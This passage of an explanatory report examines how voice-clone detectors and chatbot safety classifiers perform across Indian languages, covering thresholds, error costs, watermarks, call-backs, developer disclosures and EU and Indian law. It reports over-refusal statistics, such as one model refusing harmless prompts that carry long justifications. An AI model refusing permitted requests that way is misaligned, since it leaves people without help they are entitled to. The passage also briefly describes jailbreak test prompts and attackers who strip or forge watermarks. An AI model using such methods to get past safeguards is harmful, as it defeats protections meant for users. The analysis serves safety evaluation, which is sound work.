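3. Compare the EERs and the thresholds where they occur. If the EERs are similar and low, set separate thresholds and stop there.
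4. If the EER is much higher in one language, test other available detectors before training anything. Choose thresholds for all of them that flag the same share of real calls, then compare how many clones they miss.
5. If none is good enough, fine-tune the best one on matched pairs. Start with two or three dissimilar generators and several languages, and keep at least one generator out of training to test the result.
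6. Build a separate model or a new design only if the fine-tuned detector still fails.

The health service can follow the same order for its classifier, with harmless messages in place of real calls and harmful messages in place of cloned ones. It should test the classifier on every script its users write in.

### When to test again

A new generator does not change the false positive rate if the detector, threshold and phone line stay the same, because every real recording still gets the same score. Only the false negative rate needs a new test. Fursule and colleagues report false positive rates above 70% after applying thresholds chosen for one attack to others, but a change of attack alone cannot produce that result. They also list among their limitations that they did not test how the thresholds carry over to unseen attacks, so the figure is a poor basis for a retest rule.

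When a generator that can clone Marathi voices becomes available, the bank could clone the voices of 200 consenting speakers, once each, and count how many clones its detector misses at the current threshold. If the bank can accept missing 10% of clones, 11 or fewer misses would mean the true rate is probably below that limit. If the detector misses more than 11, the bank should test more clips, and lower the threshold or retrain the detector if the rate is still too high. It should repeat the test for each main language, because a generator's quality can vary between languages.

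A detector needs a full retest after retraining, because retraining can also shift its scores for real speech. *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026) trained the same model on either varied real speech or varied generators. The two versions had almost equal EERs, but one reached its EER at a threshold of −1.38 and the other at 1.45. After any retraining, the bank should reset the threshold for every language and test all the old generators along with the new one. It should also recheck real calls whenever it adopts a new codec or phone system, even if the detector has not changed.

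## Deciding where a safeguard may be deployed

Some gap between languages will probably remain even after the bank in Pune has adjusted its thresholds and retrained its detector. Whether the bank can still use the detector on Marathi calls depends on what happens to flagged callers and who bears the loss when a cloned voice goes undetected.

### Who bears each error

If a bank's detector wrongly flags a genuine caller's voice as synthetic, she may have to answer one more question or may lose access to her money. There seems to be no public case of a bank turning callers away because their language or accent led a detector to make this error, but a caller who fails a voice check may never learn the reason.

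When a detector misses a cloned voice, the person who is defrauded bears the loss. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who heard what sounded like an acquaintance asking for help with a hospital emergency. He transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour. India has no official figure for losses to cloned voices, but the government counted about 2.8 million complaints and 225 billion rupees in losses from all cyber-fraud in 2025, or roughly 80,000 rupees per complaint.

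When journalists use a detector on a leaked recording, an error can damage the speaker's reputation or help them escape responsibility. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, runs a service that sends suspicious recordings to forensic experts. Its report on detection tools, *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), mentions a real video of a former chief minister of Yangon, in Myanmar, that online detectors flagged as fake. Rebelo, an Indian fact-checker, told The Quint that detection tools produce many false positives and that cloned voices are nearly undetectable.

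Speakers can also exploit the uncertainty. In 2023, a finance minister of Tamil Nadu said that two leaked clips of his voice were fabrications. Three expert teams examined the clips for Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023). They disagreed about the first clip, which was noisy, but all judged the clearer second one authentic. One company argued that no text-to-speech system could produce English with that southern Indian accent so well. That argument would be weaker now because listeners have since rated cloned Indian accents highly.

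The case closest to the bank's problem comes from the Maharashtra election of November 2024. A party published audio clips as evidence against two opponents, who both said the voices were fake. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which checks suspicious media for a group of fact-checkers, ran the clips through several detectors. *Audio clips of Sule & Patole shared by BJP likely AI-generated* (Baruah, 2024) reports that the tools strongly indicated synthesis in most of the clips but found little evidence of it in one short clip. The unit gave the clip's length and the tools' insufficient training in Marathi as possible reasons. Nobody has established how that clip was made, so it is unclear whether the result was a false negative.

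Other cases have the same ambiguity. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) explains that some tools could not analyse a leaked Cambodian recording because they did not support Khmer, but that noise and heavy compression also made the clip difficult. People also tend to send experts the recordings that are hardest to judge, so the cases show what kinds of harm occur but not how often, and they cannot replace error rates for each language.

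With a safety classifier, the user suffers from both kinds of error. A pregnant woman whose harmless question is blocked gets no advice, and a user whose chatbot gives a dangerous answer may not know that a filter should have stopped it. The Bangla tests showed that people who type in Latin letters may have much less protection than people who use the native script.

### What the errors cost

The hypothetical languages A, B and C from the section on measures have the same equal error rate but different error rates at the bank's threshold of 2. Suppose again that each has 100,000 calls, 10 of them synthetic, and that every missed clone costs somebody 50,000 rupees. Without a detector, the loss in each language is 500,000 rupees.

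Suppose a flag leads to an extra check that costs 20 rupees and is always right. In A, the checks then cost about 2,285 × 20 rupees and the missed clones cost about 0.23 × 50,000 rupees, for a total of about 57,000 rupees. Now suppose a flag blocks the caller instead, and each genuine caller who is blocked loses 500 rupees in time, travel and delayed payments.

| | A | B | C | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
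| Real calls flagged | 2,275 | 15,864 | 135 | 0 |
| Synthetic calls missed, on average | 0.23 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 10 |
| Cost if a flag triggers a check, in rupees | 57,000 | 318,000 | 82,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost if a flag blocks the caller, in rupees | 1,149,000 | 7,933,000 | 147,000 | 500,000 |

The detector is worth using in all three languages if a flag triggers the extra check, but only in C if a flag triggers blocking. In A and B, blocking does more harm than good. The bank should therefore decide what a flag may trigger separately for each language, using the errors it has measured in that language.

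The general rule needs only a few quantities. With n calls, k clones, a loss L per missed clone and a cost c per false flag, a detector with false positive rate f and false negative rate m reduces the total cost if

f < (1 − m) × kL / ((n − k)c)

This leaves out the small cost of checking the clones that the detector catches. For a 20-rupee check, the limit on f is 25% × (1 − m). For a 500-rupee block, it is 1% × (1 − m), so even a detector that caught every clone would exceed the limit if it flagged more than 1% of real callers.

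The threshold should also depend on the action. If the bank had to block flagged callers in A, it could raise the threshold from 2 to 3. A would then have C's error rates, and its cost would fall from 1,149,000 rupees to 147,000. Raising the threshold to 4 would do the same for B. In exchange, the detector would miss 16% of clones. Checking is still cheaper than blocking in every language, so blocking makes sense only when no reliable check is available.

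The number of clones is the least certain input. If there were 1 clone in 100,000 calls instead of 10, having no detector would cost 50,000 rupees. The detector with checks would cost about 47,000 rupees in A, 317,000 in B and 11,000 in C, so it would no longer be worth using in B.

A total cost also doesn't show who bears it. The bank pays for the checks, but blocked callers bear most of the 500-rupee cost, so a bank that counted only its own expenses might choose to block. The burden can also fall repeatedly on the same people. If errors were independent, a customer who called once a month would have an 87% chance of at least one false flag a year in B and a 24% chance in A. In practice, errors cluster by voice, so some customers would face a check on nearly every call and others almost never.

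### Withholding a product until protection is comparable

One response to a gap is to delay launching a product in a language until its safeguards work about as well in that language as in English. Launching sooner exposes speakers of that language to a risk that English speakers don't face, usually without their knowing it. Delaying the launch also gives the company a stronger reason to pay for test data, in Marathi for example, than it would have after launching.

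A poor tool can also be worse than none. WITNESS's experts analysed a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan, but their detectors had not been trained on such audio, and anlen argues that giving no answer was better than giving a bad one. In a Mexican case that anlen and Wojciak describe, journalists ran an original photograph and a manipulated version through public detectors. The results conflicted, and one tool labelled the original as manipulated, which added to the confusion.

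The strength of this argument depends on whether the product creates the danger or responds to it. Fraudsters can already clone Marathi voices, whether or not the bank has a detector. Withholding the detector from speakers of B would let all ten clones through instead of almost none, and would cost 500,000 rupees instead of 318,000 with checks. The case for waiting is much better for products that create the danger. A health chatbot can give a dangerous answer only if somebody deploys it, and a voice cloning service that adds Marathi gives fraudsters a new tool.

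While the health service delays the chatbot, women who would have had an answer about pregnancy get none. The service could release a narrower version first. In romanised Marathi, where the chatbot's guard model is weak or untested, it could give only prewritten answers that a nurse had approved.

Comparable protection across languages is an incomplete standard. AASIST3, for example, did equally badly on English and six Asian languages. A company could also close a gap by making its English detector worse. Any rule that limits gaps between languages therefore needs to limit the error rates themselves as well.

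It is also unclear how long the wait would be. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, Wojciak and anlen (2025) see audio detection moving towards models that work equally well in every language. But they say detectors still performed worse on Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, and attribute this to missing training data.

### Deploying with disclosure and human review

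The opposing view is that delaying deployment also denies protection to speakers of the languages that already have the least. An imperfect detector can flag suspicious calls for a person to review, and the mistakes that person corrects show developers where the detector fails. Publishing an error rate for each language lets customers and regulators see the gap and press for improvement.

Fact-checkers at India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit already work this way. They receive audio and video through a WhatsApp tipline and run them through several tools. The unit's head explained for the World Economic Forum (2024) that they send an item to forensic experts if at least three tools indicate manipulation, then publish a report. *Audio Spoof Detection for Indian setting* (Singh, 2025) reports that the head says fake audio is a more urgent problem for Indian fact-checkers than fake video.

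Expert review can settle a case that tools alone would not. In April 2024, social media users attributed an angry recording in Telugu and English to a party leader's wife, and the party dismissed it as a deepfake. NewsMeter's *Bhuvaneswari's Audio* (2024) reports that two outside teams concluded that AI had not generated the voice. But neither team confirmed who was speaking. Finding that a voice is human does not identify the speaker, because an impersonator would pass the same test.

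Reviewers need to know the language of the recording they are checking. Wojciak and anlen say that a linguist who spoke native Spanish helped authenticate a recording attributed to a former Bolivian president by examining its rhythm and grammar. In other cases, the experts did not know the language and had to rely on the tools' results, so they could not spot false positives or negatives. Human review therefore adds little when reviewers do not know the languages in which the detector is weakest.

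Consulting more tools is not a full substitute. DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test* describes an August 2025 trial of ten clips. One tool classified four correctly, three of them in English, but this is not evidence of a language gap because the number of English clips in the trial is unknown. On another platform, six models often gave very different scores, in some cases ranging from 0.1% to 99% for the same clip. A rule that requires three tools to agree can also fail if none of them was trained on Marathi, because a Marathi clone might never reach an expert.

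The bank's reviewers would likewise see only the calls that the detector flagged, so they could correct false positives but would never hear the clones it missed. Review would help speakers of B much more than speakers of C. If each call took five minutes to review, B would need about 1,320 hours of review per 100,000 calls, compared with 190 for A and 12 for C, and the reviewers would have to speak the language. The experiment with English and Mandarin clips showed that even attentive listeners miss many fakes. Calling the customer back on their registered number would be quicker and more reliable than listening for signs of synthesis.

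Disclosure has limits too. Fact-checkers told WITNESS that they often find confidence scores hard to interpret. A notice that the detector makes more errors in Marathi helps a regulator, but not a caller who cannot choose another check. Deployment with disclosure is therefore defensible where a flag has mild consequences and the caller can quickly overcome it.

### Relying on provenance marks and call-backs

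A third approach is to check for markers of a recording's origin instead of judging the sound of the voice. A generator can add a watermark, an inaudible signal that a decoder can detect. A recording can also carry signed metadata about its origin. Neither method requires a model of how real Marathi sounds, so both might avoid the language gap altogether.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AudioMarkBench*, tested whether watermarks depend on language. They added watermarks from three systems, AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark, to 20,000 real clips, 800 in each of 25 languages, including Bengali and Tamil. With suitable thresholds, every system had false positive and false negative rates below 1% on unaltered clips.

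Liu and colleagues found noticeable differences between languages after they degraded the audio. Watermarks survived added noise better in Georgian than in most other languages. Esperanto clips kept AudioSeal's mark relatively well but lost WavMark's more often. As with detectors, languages had no fixed ranking. Noise also removed marks from women's voices more often than from men's. Watermarks depend less on language than many detectors do, but a bank would still have to test them on its own callers and phone lines.

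Few others have checked. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), which introduced AudioSeal, tested how well the watermark carried over to Mandarin, French, Italian and Spanish, but not to any Indian language. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) finds that benchmarks for watermarks in text, images, audio and video mostly leave out differences between languages and groups.

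Compression is a bigger threat to watermarks than language is. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the codecs EnCodec, SoundStream and Opus could remove the marks while leaving the speech sounding good. However, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) reports that AudioSeal and WavMark preserved at least 99.7% of the hidden bits across six codecs. AudioSeal's mark lies mostly below 2,000 hertz, so it also survives conversion to the sampling rate of a telephone call. The two benchmarks may disagree because they used different codecs and compression levels. *CRAW* (2026) reports that neural codecs, noise removal and other processing that rebuilds speech still significantly damage existing watermarks.

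Some watermark decoders also raise false alarms. The decoder for Perth, another system in the 2026 benchmark, flagged 4.3% of clips that had no watermark. At that rate, it would flag about 4,300 of 100,000 real calls, nearly twice as many as the detector flags in language A.

The main weakness is that a fraudster can use a generator that adds no mark, which even an error-free decoder would miss. The absence of a mark is therefore not evidence that a voice is real. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows how the decoder works can also remove a mark or forge one on real speech. Signed metadata has the same gap in coverage, and phone calls do not carry it. The bank can treat a mark as a strong reason to check a call, but it still needs protection against unmarked clones.

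A call-back provides much of that protection in any language. The bank ends the call and rings the number in the customer's account. Seth advises families to do the same, using a number already saved in the phone. Nobody has to recognise a clone for this to work, but people do have to stay calm. Fraudsters make that harder by inventing emergencies that demand an immediate transfer, as Punjab National Bank warned its customers in IANS's *PNB warns customers against AI voice cloning, deepfake frauds* (2026). A bank can require a call-back for its own transactions, but nobody can require one for a call between relatives.

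Calling back all 100,000 callers at 20 rupees each would cost 2 million rupees, four times the loss it could prevent. But suppose only 10,000 callers want to move money or change account details, and all ten clones are among them. Calling back all 10,000 would cost 200,000 rupees. Running the detector on those calls and calling back only the flagged callers would cost about 16,000 rupees in A, 33,000 in B and 80,000 in C.

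The detector is cheaper than the universal call-back if the bank knows the detector's error rates. In languages where the bank doesn't know them, the universal call-back costs less than half as much as having no protection, and it treats every caller alike. The call-back fails if the fraudster controls the customer's phone number, and it can lock out a customer who has lost her phone, so the bank needs another way to verify customers in both cases, such as a branch visit.

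### An acceptance procedure

The bank can combine the three approaches by using the safeguard in each language only for the purposes that the test results for that language support. The numerical limits below are examples, and the law may require stricter ones.

1. Decide what a flag will do before testing. The default should be a check that the caller can complete at once. For the health service, a flagged question should lead to a nurse or to approved advice on the topic, so that a false positive does not leave a woman without any answer.

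2. List the groups to test. For the bank, these are its main languages, code-mixed calls, English spoken by Indian customers and the larger regional dialects, with separate results for women and men. For the health service, they are each language in each script its users write. Test over the real phone line or in the real app. As anlen and Wojciak recommend, people from outside the development team who know the region and language should take part.

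3. Set error limits for every group, and apply them to the upper end of each 95% interval so that a small test cannot pass by luck. Cost alone is too lenient, since a 20-rupee check would justify flagging nearly a quarter of real callers if the detector caught every clone. The bank might allow at most 5% false positives, and at most 10% false negatives for each generator. With enough clips, A would pass, B would fail on false positives and C on false negatives. Both would pass with their own thresholds of 3 and 1.

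4. Require much stronger evidence before a flag may block anyone. In the cost example, the false positive rate must be below 1%. Showing this takes about 300 independent speakers without a single error, or more if there are any errors. Blocking should also be a last resort, for cases where neither a call-back nor another check is possible.

5. Use a fallback wherever a group is untested or has failed. The bank should ignore the detector's score for those customers and call back before every transfer or change of details. It can identify them by the language recorded in their account. A fact-checking tool should state that it has not been tested in the language instead of showing a score that looks like any other.

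6. Give people a way to appeal. A flagged caller should be able to reach someone who speaks her language, learn that an automated voice check caused the delay, and prove her identity in another way during the same call. If the detector flags her again after she has done so, the bank should switch her permanently to call-backs. Simply exempting her would leave her unprotected against a clone. A person whose public recording a tool has called fake needs a written explanation of the evidence and a correction as prominent as the original claim.

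7. Monitor each group after release. Because clones are so rare, the share of calls flagged is almost the same as the false positive rate. In A, the bank should expect about 2,285 flags per 100,000 calls, and chance alone would seldom move the total by more than about 100 if calls were independent. A larger change calls for a new test. Missed clones leave no such trace until a victim complains, so the bank should regularly send clones of consenting volunteers through its own line, in every language.

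8. Name the person who can switch the detector off, and the conditions for doing so. These should include a group exceeding its error limit, and a developer that stops issuing updates. anlen and Wojciak ask whether tools have such a retirement plan, because an outdated detector may continue to produce scores long after fraudsters have moved on to generators it cannot recognise.

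## What developers disclose and what the law requires by language

If developers published error rates for each language, the bank and the health service could skip much of the testing that an acceptance procedure requires. A buyer in Pune can find safety results in Hindi for a few chatbots and classifiers from large developers, but rarely in Marathi. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each language, but only for the official languages of EU countries. India's 2026 rules on synthetic content require labels and fast removal, but set no standard for how well a detector or classifier must work in any language.

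The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges the problem. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes evidence that safety training can be less effective when people write in languages other than English, particularly languages with little data or mixtures of languages.

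### Anthropic's results for Hindi

In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. It has separate results for Hindi and six other languages. The table shows how often each Anthropic model tested gave a harmful answer to a harmful request, and how often it refused a harmless request that touched on a sensitive topic.

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Hindi | Harmless requests refused, English | Harmless requests refused, Hindi |
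|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.37% | 1.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.17% | 0.22% | 1.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.40% | 2.08% | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00% | 1.61% | 0.04% | 0.26% |

The two Opus models were more cautious in Hindi than in English, giving fewer harmful answers but refusing more harmless requests. This is similar to the trade-off in a detector when its scores shift relative to the threshold. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 made more errors of both kinds in Hindi, which suggests that they were slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. All these rates are low, and Anthropic leaves out the error bars for individual languages, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The tables don't separate Hindi written in Devanagari from Hindi written in Latin letters.

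The requests were also easy. Anthropic calls the test nearly saturated and tried a harder version, but only in English. Its 140,000 machine-written prompts included harmful requests that hid their intent and harmless ones with elaborate justifications. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of the harder harmless prompts and 0.04% of the easier English ones, because it tended to treat a long explanation as a sign of deceit. Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of the harder ones. A low refusal rate on the easy Hindi test is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer a woman who describes her whole situation before asking a medical question.

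Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers the same seven languages but combines their results. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through the developer interface and to 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where the company's standing instructions apply. If every language had the same number of prompts, the share of harmful answers in Hindi could be as high as 37% through the developer interface and 3.3% on the website. These extremes are unlikely because they would require perfect results in the other six languages, but the combined figures cannot rule out a substantial gap between languages.

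The combined refusal rate is more informative because it was 0% through the developer interface, which rules out a high refusal rate in Hindi. On claude.ai the combined rate was 0.34%, so the Hindi rate was at most 2.4%, again assuming equal numbers of prompts in each language.

Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time probes, so the results describe the model's own answers and not the classifiers that screen its traffic. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) has summaries of two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. They cover subjects such as honesty, elections and misuse by agents, but give no breakdown by language.

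Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page about capabilities, lists test scores of 96.6% to 99.4% for Hindi and 95.4% to 99.2% for Bengali, depending on the model. The scores exclude questions that safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, which made up at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score. If the questions were harmless, the classifiers' false positive rate on them was at most 1.7% in either language. The rate could be much higher for messages about pregnancy or violence.

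### What "supported" means

Meta's 2024 model card for Llama Guard 3 gives an F1 score and a false positive rate for each supported language, including Hindi. By contrast, when OpenAI announced a new moderation model in September 2024, it said the model had improved in 98% of 40 languages, with the largest gains in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). A buyer cannot tell from these multiples how many harmful Marathi messages the model misses, because a model that improves greatly on a very poor result can still perform poorly.

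Neural Defend's ARCAS 290M is unusually well documented for a commercial voice detector, but its paper gives no false positive rate for the four Indian languages it covers.

| Product or document | What the developer gives by language | Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card | Rates for both kinds of error | Hindi |
| Llama Guard 3 model card | F1 and false positive rate | Hindi |
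| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M paper | Missed synthetic clips, but false positives only for other languages | Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Telugu |
| OpenAI's 2024 moderation announcement | Relative improvement, without error rates | Telugu, Bengali, Marathi |
| Claude Fable 5.1 system card | A list of the languages tested, with combined error rates | Hindi |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 summaries | Neither error rates nor a list | None |

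A vendor who says that a product supports Marathi may mean that the software accepts Marathi input, that its training data included Marathi, or that somebody measured its errors in Marathi. Only the measured errors help the bank set a threshold. IndicGuard's training data included Bangla, for example, but the model missed most harmful prompts in romanised Bangla. Bangla is not on Llama Guard 3's list of supported languages, but the model still returns a verdict on a Bangla message, so an operator who never checked the list would see nothing wrong.

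At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, several developers made voluntary commitments that include stronger multilingual evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* warns that these commitments could become a box-checking exercise unless a wider group of people takes part. They would be easier to verify if they specified which error rates to publish, and for which languages and scripts.

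### Joint tests by government institutes

Public bodies have begun to run their own multilingual tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, of which Telugu was the only Indian one.

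The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 that attempted jailbreaking (overriding the model's instructions or tricking it into a harmful answer), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated the prompts by hand and by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Some languages had only part of the set. Another language model and human annotators both judged whether each response was acceptable, and the human verdict counted where the two disagreed.

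On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model had which score. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest area, with only about half of responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, its share of acceptable responses was about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

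The figures are rough. A rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points on 699 prompts and about 7 points on the 100 prompts in a single category. The published results come from one run per language, and most languages had few annotators.

In Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by partial instructions for something harmful, and they produced more nonsense than in languages with plenty of data. One Telugu prompt asked whether a man living in Yokohama was the parent of someone called Mika. The response was barely comprehensible, then switched to English and discussed the actress Reese Witherspoon's birthplace. This answer disclosed nothing private, but it was a failure of competence and is hardly evidence of a working safeguard. A Telugu speaker would also be unlikely to write this prompt, which came from a Japanese dataset and kept its Japanese names.

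The language model judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15.0% of Telugu responses, more than in any other language except Japanese (18.9%). Its most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a disclaimer and then gave harmful content. A developer that based its published safety figures on this judge alone could overstate the safety of its Telugu responses by up to 15 percentage points.

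Labels can also change between countries. The Canadian team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement, because the poem's Canadian copyright expired in 2016. For an Indian deployment, someone who knows Indian law would have to check the labels as well as the translation.

Before this exercise, Singapore had organised a red-teaming event with partner institutes in nine countries. In red-teaming, people try to provoke unsafe responses. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* dates the event to November and December 2024 and describes it as the first of its kind to cover several cultures and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. Red-teaming can find failures that translated prompts miss, but it does not measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Neither exercise tested synthetic speech detectors.

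### The delayed Hindi benchmark

MLCommons, an industry and research consortium that runs benchmarks, came close to offering a public safety grade for Hindi. Its AILuminate benchmark, which supplied 400 of the prompts in the joint test, was first released in full in English. At the time, insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that French, Chinese and Hindi versions would follow in early 2025.

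MLCommons had already chosen Tattle, an Indian civic technology group, from more than 20 applicants to write 2,000 Hindi prompts, according to Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024). The prompts cover hate and sex-related crimes. The writers were experts in fields such as journalism, social work, psychology and fact-checking, according to Tattle's *Building a Safety Benchmark Dataset in Hindi*. They wrote in Hindi from the start, which avoids the problems of translated tests. But two categories are too few for a general grade, and a health service would also need prompts on medical advice and self-harm.

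In November 2025, MLCommons offered public grades for English and French and listed Hindi as still in development. In June 2026, it described multilingual testing as a research project. More than a year after the planned date for Hindi, a buyer could therefore compare chatbots' grades in French but not in Hindi.

### Facebook's missing Hindi and Bengali classifiers

Harmful content can go unchecked when nobody outside a company knows which languages its classifiers cover. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed documents that included an internal study of networks spreading anti-Muslim content in India. According to the study, Facebook never flagged or acted on much of this content because it lacked classifiers in Hindi and Bengali.

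Facebook replied that it had introduced hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020, and classifiers for violence and incitement in both languages in 2021. The two accounts could both be true, because a hate speech classifier may exist and still miss most of the relevant posts, or it may not cover rumours and calls for violence. Facebook did not publish error rates by language, which would have shown how much protection users had.

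Facebook's new classifiers filled a gap in coverage. The disclosures did not lead India to require platforms to publish accuracy by language. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act does require this, but only for EU languages.

### What EU law requires

| Law | Main duty | Performance by language |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, online intermediaries in general | Report the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation every year | Not required |
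| Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines | Report indicators of accuracy in more detail | Required for official languages of EU countries |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark synthetic content and disclose deepfakes | Not required |
| India's IT Rules, 2026 amendments | Label synthetic content, check users' declarations and remove unlawful content quickly | Not required |

The general reporting duty in the Digital Services Act has applied since 17 February 2024, according to the European Commission. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have a stricter duty. Article 42(2)(c), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires them to break down their indicators of accuracy "by each official language of the Member States".

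They must also report how many human moderators they have for each of those languages, and the moderators' language skills and training. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) examined the first reports under these rules. The number of moderators helps show whether anyone can correct a classifier's mistakes, but it doesn't measure those mistakes.

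Since then, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has set common templates for the reports, which should make platforms easier to compare. Readers still have to check how each platform calculates accuracy. If a platform bases the figure on how many automated removals it later reverses, the figure reflects only the false positives that somebody noticed. A classifier that flagged almost nothing in one language would cause few reversals and look accurate, even if it missed nearly all the harmful posts.

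The duty to report accuracy covers Maltese, which has roughly half a million speakers, but not Marathi, which has 83 million. A platform may use the same Marathi classifier in Mumbai and Berlin without reporting its accuracy in either city. The Act also concerns the moderation of online content, so a bank learns nothing from it about a detector for phone calls.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of speech generators, among others, to mark their output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with some exceptions, such as for law enforcement. The 2024 text set these duties to start on 2 August 2026.

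Article 50 does not require providers to show that a mark survives equally well in every language. Given the differences AudioMarkBench found, a provider that tested only English could overestimate how robust its mark is in Tamil.

### India's rules and the three-hour deadline

On 10 February 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended its 2021 rules for online intermediaries to cover synthetic content, giving platforms ten days to prepare. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, the main changes are labels and provenance information for synthetic material, a three-hour deadline for removing flagged unlawful content, and wider duties to detect and block such content proactively.

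Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* explains that synthetic content means audio or visual material created or altered by computer to seem real. A cloned Marathi voice on social media therefore needs a label, but a romanised threat from a chatbot does not, because it is only text. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) points out that the shorter removal deadlines cover all content, so they still apply to the threat if it is unlawful.

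Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use "appropriate technical measures" to check the answers, according to Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*. Checking audio that has no watermark or other provenance data may depend on a synthetic speech detector. The amendments set no accuracy requirement for the detector.

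If a platform used the detector from the constructed example with its threshold at 2, the detector would mislabel the recordings of about 16% of the language B users who truthfully declared them real. The platform could wrongly label thousands of people's voices as synthetic and still say it had deployed a technical measure.

The three-hour limit applies to court or government orders and replaces a 36-hour limit, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY notifies Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Amendment*. For complaints about intimate images or impersonation, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. An order or complaint usually identifies a particular post, so the platform does not need a classifier to find that post, but it may need one to find copies or to help decide whether a complaint is justified.

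Suppose a platform has one reviewer on duty who understands Bhojpuri, and each clip takes five minutes to check, so the reviewer can check 24 clips in two hours. If 100 impersonation complaints arrive together, the platform must judge the other 76 clips by a detector's score or a machine translation, or remove them without checking them. The platform can be more careful in a language where it has a reliable detector and plenty of reviewers.

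The rules also make wrongful removal the safer mistake for a platform. Lexplosion notes that a platform does not lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post, by removing content in compliance with the rules. Missing a deadline can put that protection at risk. People who speak a language that the classifier handles poorly may therefore have more of their lawful posts removed. Chambers raises concerns about due process and freedom of expression. Differences between languages will be hard to see unless platforms report removals and successful appeals by language.

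Such a duty would fit naturally into India's existing rules. The 2021 version already requires large platforms to review their automated tools for accuracy, fairness and bias, but not to publish the results by language. A later amendment lets users choose to receive a platform's terms in English or any of the 22 scheduled languages, such as Santali, but platforms need not show that their classifiers can recognise threats in those languages.
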